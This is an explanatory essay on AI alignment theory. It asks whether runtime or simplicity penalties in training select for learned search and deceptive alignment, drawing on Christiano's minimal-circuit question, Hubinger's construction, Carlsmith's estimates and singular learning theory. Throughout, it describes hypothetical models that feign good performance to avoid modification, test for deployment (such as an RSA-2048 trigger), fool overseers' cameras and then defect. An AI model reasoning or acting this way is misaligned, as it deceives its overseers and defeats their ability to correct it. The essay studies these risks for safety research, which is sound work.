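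In language models, additional training seems to replace less run-time computation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a 2023 hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that doubling training computation makes up for halving run-time computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used OpenAI's benchmark data on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. He estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in run-time computation typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers.

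| Source | Setting | Run-time computation replaced by 10 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex, 9×9 board | about 15 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson (hypothesis) | Language models | 10 times |
| Ord | Reinforcement learning for language models | about 3 times |

The last figure depends on Ord's rate being constant over the whole range. If that figure is right, developers who want better answers will mostly have to pay for longer computation on every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord from a research organization that tracks AI trends, accepts that run-time costs recur with each use, while developers can spread training costs over many uses. It objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

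The most direct test of Vendrov's opportunity cost comes from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They studied how large a language model should be when it can answer a question several times and succeeds if any answer is right. Training takes about 6ND operations and the attempts take about 2Nk per token, where N is now the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and k the number of attempts. With two billion operations per token for the attempts, a model with ten million parameters can make 100 attempts and one with 500 million can make two.

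More attempts help only on questions the model sometimes gets right. If it has a 10% chance on every question, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 65% of the time. If it always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others, ten attempts solve only a tenth. Roberts and colleagues therefore modeled how difficulty varies between questions.

They fitted their formulas to 106 snapshots of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight fairly simple tasks. Under a fixed run-time budget, the best model was much smaller than under the standard recipe, trained on many more tokens per parameter, and sampled many times. Roberts and colleagues then trained models of this kind, which outperformed those built to the standard recipe. So a single pass through the largest network that fit the budget was not the best use of it, contrary to what one might expect from Vendrov's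 argument. Because the smaller models also got more training per parameter, the best design did more of the work in advance as well as more at run time.

The scoring rule may overstate the benefit of repeated attempts, because it assumes that someone can always recognize the right answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis of models that pick the best of several candidates, takes scoring quality into account. In this analysis, more run-time computation beats more training when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

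*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) includes an effect that the toy model leaves out, in which training makes each later run-time attempt more effective. It analyzes a simple linear model with a fixed budget to divide between training examples and run-time attempts. As in the toy model, the best division equalizes the marginal gains, but it shifts toward more training until the added effect levels off. A policy that searched internally would depend on training in the same way, since it would have to learn both to propose plans and to score them.

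## Minimal circuits and runtime penalties as a safety measure

A penalty on running time might remove the danger from policies that search competently for ways to reach the wrong goal. In a strong version of this proposal, the penalty is heavy enough that training produces only amortized heuristics and never a mesa-optimizer. A weaker version allows some search but relies on deception taking extra computation. Colognese argued for the weaker version in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, reasoning that a program that only pretends to perform well must spend computation planning the pretense, so a training process that favors fast programs may not select it.

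Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical situation in which a mesa-optimizer has an objective that differs from the one training rewards, but scores well on the rewarded objective because it predicts that training would otherwise modify it. Once it expects no further modification, it pursues its own objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible. Training can modify the robot after the first episode and after the second, but not later. If it goes straight to B, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. To choose the second plan, the robot needs an objective that extends over several episodes, some model of what training rewards, and an expectation that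 the threat of modification will end, none of which is needed by a policy that simply walks to A.

### Christiano's open problem

Paul Christiano posed a version of the question in 2018, in *Open question*. He used the word "daemon" for a goal-directed program that predicts well only because good predictors survive selection. He was fairly convinced that a pure simplicity prior like Solomonoff's would produce daemons, and his intuition was that the cause was "too much compute". He suspected that selecting only for computational efficiency would not produce them. To make this precise, he asked whether the boolean circuit with the fewest gates that solves a problem can be a daemon.

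His intuition was that it can't. Suppose a circuit uses 200 gates to decide whether to predict well, and in training it always decides yes. Replacing those gates with a constant "yes" makes the circuit smaller, so the original wasn't the smallest. The new circuit also can't decide to stop predicting well.

This is hard to turn into a proof, because the 200 gates may not be separable from the rest. In an extreme case, the daemon might be cryptographically obfuscated, and then no efficient procedure could make the circuit smaller. A smaller circuit may still exist, but a proof would have to show this without an efficient way to build it. Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods involve a strong simplicity prior, but he valued it as a simple model of harder problems.

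Commenters proposed small circuits that could still be dangerous. In one example, a circuit has to predict what Paul would say about an input after n steps of thought, for any n up to ten. It could simulate all ten steps and use a selector to pick out the answer at step n. A smaller circuit could omit the selector and always return the answer at step ten. Its predictions would be correct in training if the simulated Paul never used the extra steps to change his answer on an input that could occur there. He could still change it on other inputs.

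In another example, a circuit plays a series of games and wins by simulating its opponent to predict the opponent's moves. The opponent knows that later games will be different. In the early games, the opponent plays a strategy whose best reply is the one it can punish most severely later, so the circuit wins in training and then loses the later games.

Christiano's intuition doesn't cover these cases, because the circuit has to simulate someone's reasoning to solve the problem. But the dangerous agent was already part of the problem. It would be more worrying if the smallest circuit contained such an agent when the task didn't call for one.

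In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. This is broader than Christiano's question because it also covers search that isn't deceptive. Taken literally, the conjecture looks false. Suppose the input lists the lengths of 1,000 routes and the task is to name the shortest. Any route could be the shortest, so every correct circuit has to take all of them into account. The smallest such circuit presumably compares the routes on a single criterion, which is close to the definition of explicit search. To hold, the conjecture would have to exclude tasks that ask for the best of several options.

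### Hubinger's construction

In September 2019, Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit can be deceptive even without an agent in the problem. If a task is varied enough, the smallest circuit may learn a policy for each situation, and that policy may be neither small nor fast.

1. Describe each task T as a set of states and actions, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. Let V(π, T) be the expected total reward of policy π on task T.
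2. Take a set of tasks and a threshold B. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over the set is at least B. Assume that this circuit searches for a good policy for whatever task it receives, and then runs that policy.
3. Assume that on one task in the set, T_bad, the policy it finds is deceptive.
4. Combine the tasks into a single task T*. It contains all their states, with the original actions, transitions and rewards, and no way to move from one task's states to another's. Each episode starts by choosing one of the original tasks at random, with equal probability.
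5. A policy's expected reward on T* is its average reward on the original tasks. If it earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks, it earns 0.8 on T*. The circuits that reach B on T* are therefore the same ones that reached an average of B before, and the smallest is still π_learn.
6. Some episodes of T* start in T_bad, where π_learn finds and runs a deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for T* is therefore deceptive.

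Hubinger gave tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data" as an example of a suitable set. The fastest known method for such tasks is to train a model on the data, so he found it plausible that the smallest circuit would also train a model.

One commenter pointed out that the proof uses neither the assumption about search nor any property of deception, so it would work for any behavior that a circuit might show on some input. The proof establishes that a single task with a deceptive smallest circuit exists if and only if there is a set of tasks whose smallest circuit is deceptive on at least one of them. Hubinger agreed that the result could be much more general, but said the details about search make the assumptions plausible. So the argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3.

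To support step 3, Hubinger used the case against simplicity priors. Many short programs combine powerful optimization with a simple objective, and the simplest program for a complex task is probably one of them. Most simple objectives differ from the rewarded one, and many such programs would better achieve their objectives by scoring well in training and defecting later. He cautioned that this reasoning doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems.

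### Would the smallest circuit learn or look up?

In the comments, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected to step 2. If a search finds a particular policy for a task, a faster program could already contain that policy. People train image classifiers because nobody knows how to write one directly, but the smallest circuit exists whether or not anyone can find it. Shah imagined a program with nested "if" statements that identify the task and then run the best policy for it. In a deterministic environment, a lookup table needs to store only the best sequence of actions, which is much smaller than a full policy.

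Hubinger answered that a lookup table probably is the smallest circuit when there are few tasks. But the table grows with each task, while a learning algorithm does a constant amount of work per task, so the table eventually becomes larger.

It could take a very large number of tasks before a circuit that trains a classifier for each task is smaller than one that stores all the finished classifiers. Suppose a trained classifier takes a billion gates to run and one training step takes three billion. A circuit has no loops, so each training step needs its own gates, and 100,000 steps need 3 × 10^14. Storing the classifiers takes fewer gates until there are about 300,000 tasks. If the classifiers share most of their gates and each new task adds only 100 million, the learning circuit becomes smaller only after about three million tasks.

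Hubinger also suggested the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent for a large enough set of such functions. Shah agreed that a lookup table wouldn't work for an infinite set, but still expected the fastest program to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. He thought people use learning when they don't know enough to write those heuristics down.

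The classification tasks support Hubinger on one point. If the labeled examples are part of the input, there are too many possible data sets to store an answer for each, so the circuit has to infer something from the data. But it can do this without searching for a policy. A nearest-neighbor rule, for example, gives a new photo the label of the most similar photo in the data set, and produces no separate policy that could be deceptive. Step 2 holds only if the smallest circuit learns by a method that could also produce such a policy.

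Marc Carauleanu extended the lookup-table reply in December 2021, using a speed prior that penalizes both running time and description length. A table's length grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while its lookup time grows only logarithmically. He estimated that a learning algorithm's length grows logarithmically and that its running time eventually grows at about the same rate as the table's lookup time. The prior would then favor the learning algorithm once there are enough tasks.

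A penalty on running time alone favors a lookup table over learning, while a penalty on circuit size, or on length and time combined, can favor learning. One commenter noted that a hash table, which computes where each entry is stored, takes constant time to look something up. Another agreed that a table is always faster than learning if the program can consult only the part it needs, although reading the question and writing the answer still take time. A circuit can't skip the parts of its table that it doesn't need.

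Carauleanu saw a compressed table as a possible exception, because its length might also grow only logarithmically. The commenter Gwern asked why the decompression method wouldn't itself count as a learned inner algorithm. His example was chess endgame databases, which store the result of every position with only a few pieces left. They can take up petabytes, and an ordinary compression program can't shrink them much, but a program that computes them takes only kilobytes. He expected a prior that weighs both space and time to favor storing a few megabytes of common endgames and computing the rest when needed. A model trained on many board games could learn this method once and adapt it to each game.

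Gwern's program searches explicitly, working backward from finished games and comparing moves. But it searches over moves for an objective fixed by the rules of chess, whereas Hubinger's construction requires a search over policies that could have objectives of their own. The example is better evidence that varied tasks favor search than that they favor deception.

### How the simplicity prior comes back

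*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* concludes more broadly from Hubinger's argument that both simplicity priors and speed priors are likely to select models that learn, given enough variety in the tasks and a large enough model. Hubinger added that if real-world data mostly follow simple patterns, a fast learner has to favor simple hypotheses at least somewhat. A speed prior on the circuit could therefore select a search over simple programs, which would bring back the problems with simplicity priors.

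The outer penalty can have little effect on the program that the search selects. Suppose a circuit tests a million candidate programs for up to 10,000 steps each, or ten billion steps in total. If the chosen program then spends an extra 5,000 steps on deceptive reasoning when it runs, the total rises by only 0.00005%. The limit on each candidate matters much more. Cutting it to 5,000 steps would halve the steps spent on the search, so a speed prior favors the tighter limit if some program within it performs well enough. The pressure toward speed reaches the inner search only through this limit, and only in part.

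Carauleanu mentioned a similar possibility, that a time penalty in the training loss might constrain both the learner and what it learns. Hubinger called the general difficulty of getting a model to apply the same safeguards to its own search "forwarding the guarantee", and left open which training objectives would achieve this.

A 2021 comment on Christiano's problem suggested how this might work. Suppose a training method reliably avoids deception without reducing performance. A model trained this way could still run an unsafe search internally to find a predictor X, or use the safe method to find a predictor X*. If the people judging its forecasts understand why the safe method matters, they will trust X* when the two disagree, so training rewards the model for using the safe method. The commenter thought it "totally unclear" whether a speed prior could be applied recursively like this,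 but plausible enough to keep studying such approaches.

By 2022 Hubinger thought that some speed prior might prevent deceptive alignment, as he wrote in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. The post was mainly about a related problem, how to get a model to report what it knows instead of what a human would believe. He found many extra penalties that help with this, but none that worked without a simplicity term. He didn't consider these penalties full solutions, because if the honest reporter can be arbitrarily more complex than the one that imitates human beliefs, the simplicity term can always favor the imitator.

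### Three programs compared

The 2022 forum post from the previous section, which compared storing a fact with deriving it, assumes that training has produced a mesa-optimizer, so it does not address whether the smallest circuit learns. It compares three versions of the mesa-optimizer that have the same search routine and knowledge of the world.

Two of the three programs are the policies from the previous section. The fast honest program stores a procedure for identifying a good proxy for what its environment rewards. The slow deceptive program stores only a simple objective of its own and works out the rest in every episode, including that passing training would help it reach the outside world. The third, the fast deceptive program, stores the rewarded proxy, its own objective, and a test for whether it has left training, such as whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number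 used as a cryptography challenge.

The comparison depends only on the parts the programs don't share. As in the previous section's example, the honest program stores 50 bits, optimizing takes 5,000 steps, and the slow deceptive program needs a million more steps to work out what to do. Suppose also that the simple objective takes 10 bits, the code that links it to the current environment takes another 10, and the test for deployment takes 30 bits and 100 steps.

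| Program | Bits beyond the shared parts | Steps | Levin cost | Cost at one bit per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | 50 | 5,000 | 62 | 100 |
| Slow deceptive | 20 | 1,005,000 | 40 | 10,070 |
| Fast deceptive | 90 | 5,100 | 102 | 141 |

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it scores worse under any penalties on length and time. The slow deceptive program has the lowest Levin cost in this example, so the original kind of speed prior, which penalizes time logarithmically, gives little protection here. A linear time penalty of more than about one bit per 33,000 steps favors the honest program, and a hard limit of 10,000 steps excludes the slow deceptive program.

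One commenter objected that the comparison treats the search routine as a separate part that works with any goal. Gradient descent might not produce such a part, and nobody knows how to train for one. The commenter gave the example of an agent trained to guard diamonds that learns its overseers judge it through cameras, and so acts to fool the cameras. This agent needs no secret objective, and a speed prior wouldn't prevent its behavior. The post's author agreed that the argument didn't apply to this case.

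Another commenter thought the slow program's extra work would shrink as optimizers improved, because a capable planner would work out what people want as part of ordinary planning. The author replied that an honest program could then work this out with just as little computation and wouldn't need to store it either. The commenter eventually accepted that a deceptive program has to be either slower or more complex than an honest one.

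The author limited the conclusion to deception that arises because the prior favors it. A policy might instead acquire a wrong objective early in training, later come to understand its situation, and then protect that objective. This would happen during training, before the comparison of finished programs mattered.

### Proxy goals as saved computation

Even the honest program optimizes a proxy, which might no longer match what its designers want outside training. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that a time penalty makes such proxies more likely, and called it a "double-edged sword". A mesa-optimizer that pursues the rewarded objective has to work out which intermediate results lead to it, and this may take a lot of computation. Training can save that time by giving the mesa-optimizer good proxies as its objective instead.

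Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate the effect of a runtime penalty. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to reason that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children 20 years later. Disliking pain is much faster, and it works as a proxy as long as pain stays linked to spreading genes. A runtime penalty can favor such a proxy even if it leads to somewhat worse performance.

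The same paper describes a cleaning robot whose objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It does well in training, where the dust is on the floor, but in a home it might vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. Suppose checking whether a plan leaves the room as its owner wants takes 50,000 steps, and predicting how much dust it collects takes 500. With a penalty of one bit per 100 steps, using dust as the proxy saves 495 bits. Under Levin cost, it saves less than seven bits if these steps account for all the running time.

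A description-length penalty can favor proxies too. More objectives match the rewarded one only in training than match it everywhere, so some proxies are probably simpler than the rewarded objective. A time penalty may therefore reduce search while making the remaining search more likely to pursue the wrong goal.

### Carlsmith's comparison of the costs

Carlsmith compared the extra computation that deception requires with the bits saved by a simpler goal. A deceptive model has to reason that performing well in training serves its goal, and check whether it can safely stop pretending. If it also tries to undermine its overseers during training, it has to avoid getting caught. He thought the reasoning might be easy, but the checking could be hard when overseers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. Undermining the overseers would take the most computation, just as a spy who sabotages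 a project has a harder job than one who only pretends to be loyal.

For a rough estimate, he imagined a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to perform well in training takes at least ten of those steps, and the network can't start on its task until it has decided, the deception uses about 0.1% of its computation. He conservatively estimated that a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters. The share of computation lost is a thousand times the share of parameters saved, so he guessed that the lost computation matters more.

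He noted several problems with the estimate. The network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or keep the conclusion in memory. But a stored conclusion takes up space, possibly as much as a more complex goal would. Training could also keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it.

The estimate also depends on comparing shares of two different resources. Under Levin cost, ten extra steps in 10,000 add only about 0.0014 bits, so a goal that is one bit simpler more than offsets them. Carlsmith's comparison makes more sense on his preferred account, in which spare capacity matters because it leads to more reward.

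He also considered increasing the penalty on computation, for example by giving models less time or making them plan in text that people can read, though this might make them less useful. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger was more generally pessimistic. Hubinger argued that larger networks allow more computation, so continued scaling favors simpler and slower algorithms, and that the smallest network that fits its training data tends to perform worst on new data. Shah replied that current models don't fit all their training data, so that last finding may not apply to them.

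Carlsmith gave his conclusion little weight. Differences of 0.1% in computation or 0.0001% in parameters matter only if training is sensitive enough to select for them, and he thought choices such as when to stop training or how much reasoning a model can write out could easily have a larger effect.

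## Which prior describes neural network training

Whether training can select for differences as small as those in Carlsmith's estimate depends on which prior training resembles and how strong that prior is relative to the evidence in the training data. Researchers have measured the prior directly in small networks, and theorists have worked out what it might be in large ones.

### Simple functions in random networks

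A network with fixed parameters computes one particular function, and many different settings of the parameters compute the same one. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the map that takes each setting to its function. If someone sets all the parameters at random, the probability P(f) of getting function f measures how much of the space of settings f occupies. They argued that this probability falls exponentially with complexity:

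P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length, and a and b are constants. The theory behind the formula doesn't prove that a given map favors simple functions, only that any such preference takes this form. Whether networks have the preference is an empirical question.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the simplicity prior on functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function is a list of 128 outputs, one per input, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they estimated it with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a list by referring back to earlier patterns. They drew 100 million random parameter settings for networks with ten layers of 40 neurons, or about 15,000 parameters.

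Earlier work had not shown that the bias causes good predictions, because researchers had no way to vary it much. Mingard and colleagues used networks built from tanh, an S-shaped function, in which drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained some networks with a narrow range and others with a range eight times as wide on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training examples, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks with the stronger bias did much better on simple functions, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

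Weakening the bias matters because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a 20-bit function as a 100-bit one. The networks with the narrow range came close to this. If the probability falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), each 20-bit function is still about 10^12 times as likely as each 100-bit function, but there are so many 100-bit functions that together they are about 10^12 times as likely as the 20-bit ones. The networks with the wide range behaved similarly. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were 10^25 times as likely as the average function, yet these networks still produced mostly complex ones.

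Carlsmith warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it has a high prior probability, since every learner would then have a simplicity bias. The experiment avoids this circularity because its compression measure doesn't depend on the network, so the result could have been the opposite.

The result is still about functions rather than algorithms, and a prior over functions doesn't distinguish a search from a table with the same outputs. The functions were also so small that even a literal simplicity prior would favor the table. A complete table for a seven-bit function takes 128 bits, far fewer than the 600 bits assumed earlier for breadth-first search.

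The preprint of this work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), also covers networks with layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. Weakening the bias again led to more errors on new images. These networks were too large for Mingard and colleagues to calculate all the probabilities, so they argued from the similar results that the same principles apply.

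### From random networks to trained ones

In principle, one could train a network by drawing random parameter settings until a setting fits the data. This is a form of Bayesian sampling, and among the functions that fit, it finds each with probability proportional to P(f). Gradient descent starts from one random setting and moves in small steps, so it could favor quite different functions. Mingard compared the two procedures in 2021 with a different group of co-authors, and Mingard and colleagues report that the procedures agree to a first approximation on many data sets and network designs.

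Mingard and colleagues ran a closer test on the seven-bit functions. They predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by multiplying the share of random networks at each complexity by the probability that the most accurate functions of that complexity fit the training examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 randomly chosen examples with a probability of about 0.9^64, or 0.1%. The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 runs of gradient descent. Trained networks with the strong bias most often computed a function simpler than the true one, while those with the weak bias tended to compute a more complex one.

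This agreement may not extend to learned search. When Mingard and colleagues calculated the Bayesian result exactly, they used Gaussian processes, which describe extremely wide networks whose hidden layers don't learn new features, and a search routine would have to consist of learned features. They acknowledge that their methods are unlikely to explain how feature learning improves predictions, and that gradient descent may add useful biases.

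### Small norm or short description

Vendrov offered a different explanation for why large networks do well on new data. In the discussion under *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, he said that gradient descent finds functions with a low norm, not a low description length. A norm measures size, here of a function or of the weights that produce it. He cited a proof for logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights, and said he had forgotten which paper showed the same for neural networks.

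The two preferences can conflict. Suppose that 100 inputs all carry the same signal, and a network has to pass it on. It can put a weight of 1 on one input or a weight of 0.01 on each of the 100. The most common penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 1 for the single weight and 0.01 for the 100 small ones, so it favors the network that uses 99 more weights. A sum of many weak contributions looks more like a collection of heuristics, which Vendrov expected training to find, than like a compact search routine.

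Vendrov contrasted gradient descent with evolution, which must fit an organism's design into its genome and so does select for short descriptions. He saw no such bottleneck in current training, because networks have far more parameters than they need. Future methods might introduce one, for instance if many computers train a network together over slow connections.

A commenter replied, much as Wentworth does, that behaviors with shorter descriptions fill more of parameter space. Vendrov asked what the short description of GPT-3 was, given its 175 billion parameters. The commenter answered that "short" was relative and could mean 500 gigabytes.

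*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) explains how giving programs equal weight can still favor those that need less code. Suppose all programs exactly 1,000 bits long get equal weight. A 600-bit program can be followed by any 400 bits of unused code, so 2^400 programs in the set do the same thing. A 610-bit program has only 2^390 such versions. The shorter program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight, as it would under a simplicity prior. Unused parameters in a network could have the same effect as unused code.

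Vendrov objected that this depends on the network. If a model only multiplies its input by an N-by-N matrix of adjustable numbers, the matrix itself is generally the shortest description of the model's behavior. Some matrices do simpler things, such as discarding part of the input, but a random matrix almost never does, so the bias toward simple behavior is negligible.

Bushnaq also doubts that the result for programs holds for every model with adjustable parameters. A family of polynomials, for example, has parameters but can't run arbitrary programs. He thought a uniform prior over parameters might resemble a uniform prior over programs in networks that can run them, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out their reasoning. He tried to prove this for transformers and found it harder than he had expected.

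Small norm and short description do coincide for one class of networks, as Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved. These networks apply the same layer in a loop, have unlimited memory, and store every weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. For a function f of description length K, the smallest possible norm satisfies

(smallest sum of the weights' p-th powers) / δ^p ~ K / log₂ K,

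where p = 2 gives the sum of squares and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. If the limit were already accurate at K = 10,000 bits, the smallest norm would be about 750 units of δ^p.

The fixed step prevents a network from lowering its norm indefinitely by spreading a job over more weights, because every nonzero weight adds at least one unit to the norm. In the example with 100 inputs, a weight of 0.01 isn't available if δ is 0.1. The logarithm appears because the position of each nonzero weight can store about log₂ K bits. Musat's construction stores a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights, and the rest of the network runs it. The loop can run for any number of steps, so minimizing the norm of such a network has the same effect as a simplicity prior that ignores running time, and the compression argument for search applies.

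The theorem concerns the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find. Musat also asked whether random weights in very wide looped networks favor short programs, as they seem to in networks without loops. The partial answer was no. When all the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, either almost no network has a small norm or almost no network ever produces output.

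### What complexity costs in a large training run

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how Bayesian learning trades fit against complexity in models such as neural networks. After n training examples, the total cost of a solution is roughly

n × L + λ × ln n,

where L is the average loss per example and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A solution whose total is one nat lower is about 2.7 times as probable.

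The second term comes from the volume argument. If two settings differ in loss by less than about 1/n per example, their total losses differ by less than one nat, so the data hardly distinguish them. The settings within this tolerance of a solution have a volume of roughly n^−λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ × ln n.

If every parameter has its own effect, λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it is smaller. One reason, which mathematician Daniel Murfet gave in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), is that scaling up a neuron's input weights and scaling down its output weights by the same factor doesn't change the network's behavior. A neuron with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3 multiplies a positive signal by 6, and so does one with weights of 4 and 1.5. Only the product matters, so the pair adds 1/2 to λ instead of 1.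 Murfet finds this example uninteresting by itself. He is more interested in the fact that different regions of the parameter space can have different symmetries, because networks there model the data in different ways.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connected λ to description length. One way to transmit a data set is to send a model, then the data encoded with that model. They proved that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by about λ × ln n. They tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, rounding each model's weights to fewer and fewer distinct values and recording the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ, so models with higher estimates were harder to compress.

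With this formula, we can estimate how strongly the prior would count against a planner. Suppose that adding one to a language model takes 1,000 effective parameters, which raises λ by 500, and that the model trains on 10^12 tokens. The planner then costs

500 × ln(10^12) ≈ 500 × 27.6 ≈ 13,800 nats,

or about 20,000 bits. Divided among all the tokens, that is about 1.4 × 10^−8 nats each. The planner repays its cost if it lowers the average loss by more than this. For example, it could improve the prediction of just 138,000 tokens in the trillion by 0.1 nats, which means raising the probability of the correct token by about a tenth.

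| Training examples | Cost of the planner | Gain per example that repays it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 6,900 nats | 0.0069 nats |
| 10^9 | 10,400 nats | 0.00001 nats |
| 10^12 | 13,800 nats | 0.000000014 nats |

In a large training run, the prior matters mainly when two solutions perform almost identically. Suppose a set of heuristics takes 1,200 effective parameters and performs exactly as well as the planner. The planner's total is then about 2,760 nats lower, which makes it overwhelmingly more probable. But this advantage would disappear if the heuristics' loss were lower by only 2.8 × 10^−9 nats per token. Whether a large network searches should therefore depend mainly on whether search performs better within the network's limits. Simplicity counts for much more in a network that learns a game from a million examples.

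These figures depend on a formula that holds only in the limit as n grows and the model stays the same. The formula omits smaller terms, and a trillion tokens may be far from the limit for a network with billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues' proof also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it exactly, which is unrealistic for a language model. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* also warns against relying too much on the limit when describing real networks.

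The Pythia experiment can't confirm the formula at the precision this example needs. A rise of 0.5 in the loss is about 36 million times the gain that offsets the planner's added complexity. Urdshals and colleagues caution that their estimates of λ are sensitive to the estimation settings and probably differ from the true values. The figure of 1,000 parameters is invented, since none of this work measures the learning coefficient of a planner.

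Bushnaq derived a related result that doesn't require independent examples or unlimited data. The total error of Bayesian learning on a network is at most the error of any chosen parameter setting, plus the information needed to specify that setting to some precision, plus an allowance for the imprecision. With little data, specifying the setting roughly can give the best bound. The result limits the error but doesn't determine which of several good networks training will find.

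### Where running time enters

Running time doesn't appear in any of these formulas. A forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an output, normally takes the same number of operations whatever the network computes, because each layer multiplies by all its weights even if most of them contribute nothing. Gradient descent therefore applies neither a linear penalty on running time nor the logarithmic penalty in Levin cost. Replying to a question about minimal circuits, Vendrov argued that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed and selects for low norm rather than low running time.

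The remaining constraints are a cap on computation, set by the number of layers, and competition for space within each layer. The cap resembles the hard compute budget described earlier. Bushnaq uses the same kind of limit when he compares network training with a version of Solomonoff's method that halts every program after a fixed number of steps.

The competition can be mild. Take one round of marking in breadth-first search. For each square, let s be the number of marks on the square and its four neighbors, and let x = s if the square is open and x = s − 5 if it is a wall. The new mark is

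max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1),

which is 1 for an open square with at least one mark nearby and 0 otherwise. This takes two neurons per square, so a ten-by-ten maze needs 200 neurons per round. That is 2% of a layer with 10,000 neurons, and the other 98% can do something else at the same time.

Running time also affects description length when a network doesn't share weights. Each of the two neurons has seven input weights (five for the marks, one for whether the square is open and one constant), and two more weights combine their outputs, making 16 weights for one square in one round. A ten-by-ten maze takes at most 99 rounds, so a fully connected network, which reuses no weights, needs 16 × 100 × 99 = 158,400 weights for the marking alone. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, needs only one set of 16 per round.

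| Network | Reuses weights across | Weights for marking | Cost at 10^12 examples | Limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Nothing | 158,400 | Up to 2.2 million nats | Number of layers |
| Convolutional | Squares | 1,584 | Up to 22,000 nats | Number of layers |
| Recurrent convolutional | Squares and rounds | 16 | Up to 220 nats | Steps that engineers allow |
| Looped, with a stopping rule | Squares and rounds | 16, plus the rule | Slightly more | None in theory |

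These penalties are upper limits, because λ is at most half the number of weights. If the turning rules take 3,000 bits, or about 2,100 nats, as assumed earlier, the prior favors them in the convolutional network and probably favors search in the recurrent one. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out the rest of the search program and mixes two ways of counting bits. But even the convolutional network's 22,000 nats is only about 2 × 10^−8 nats per example. Unrolling the loop can therefore make the prior favor the turning rules when both policies perform equally well, but a large training run can still favor search if it performs slightly better.

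A transformer in a single pass is similar to the convolutional network if each square is a separate token. It applies the same weights to every token in parallel, so it can't feed the result of one application back through the same weights. It also needs some weights to fetch the neighbors' marks.

A transformer that writes text feeds each new token back into itself, so the whole network becomes the body of a loop. Musat notes that this can make a transformer capable of any computation. But the network has to convert its internal state into symbols on every turn, so the breadth-first policy would have to write down its marks, or at least the newest ones, before starting the next round.

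In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, without loops or weight sharing. He defined a complexity measure based on the size of each weight and its influence on the output, and proved that it is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the network's function. A preference for small weights, measured this way, is thus roughly a preference for small circuits. Jacot points out that this preference is worse than a preference for short programs when a program's running time is much greater than its length. Breadth-first search is an example, because a few hundred bits of code can run for thousands of steps.

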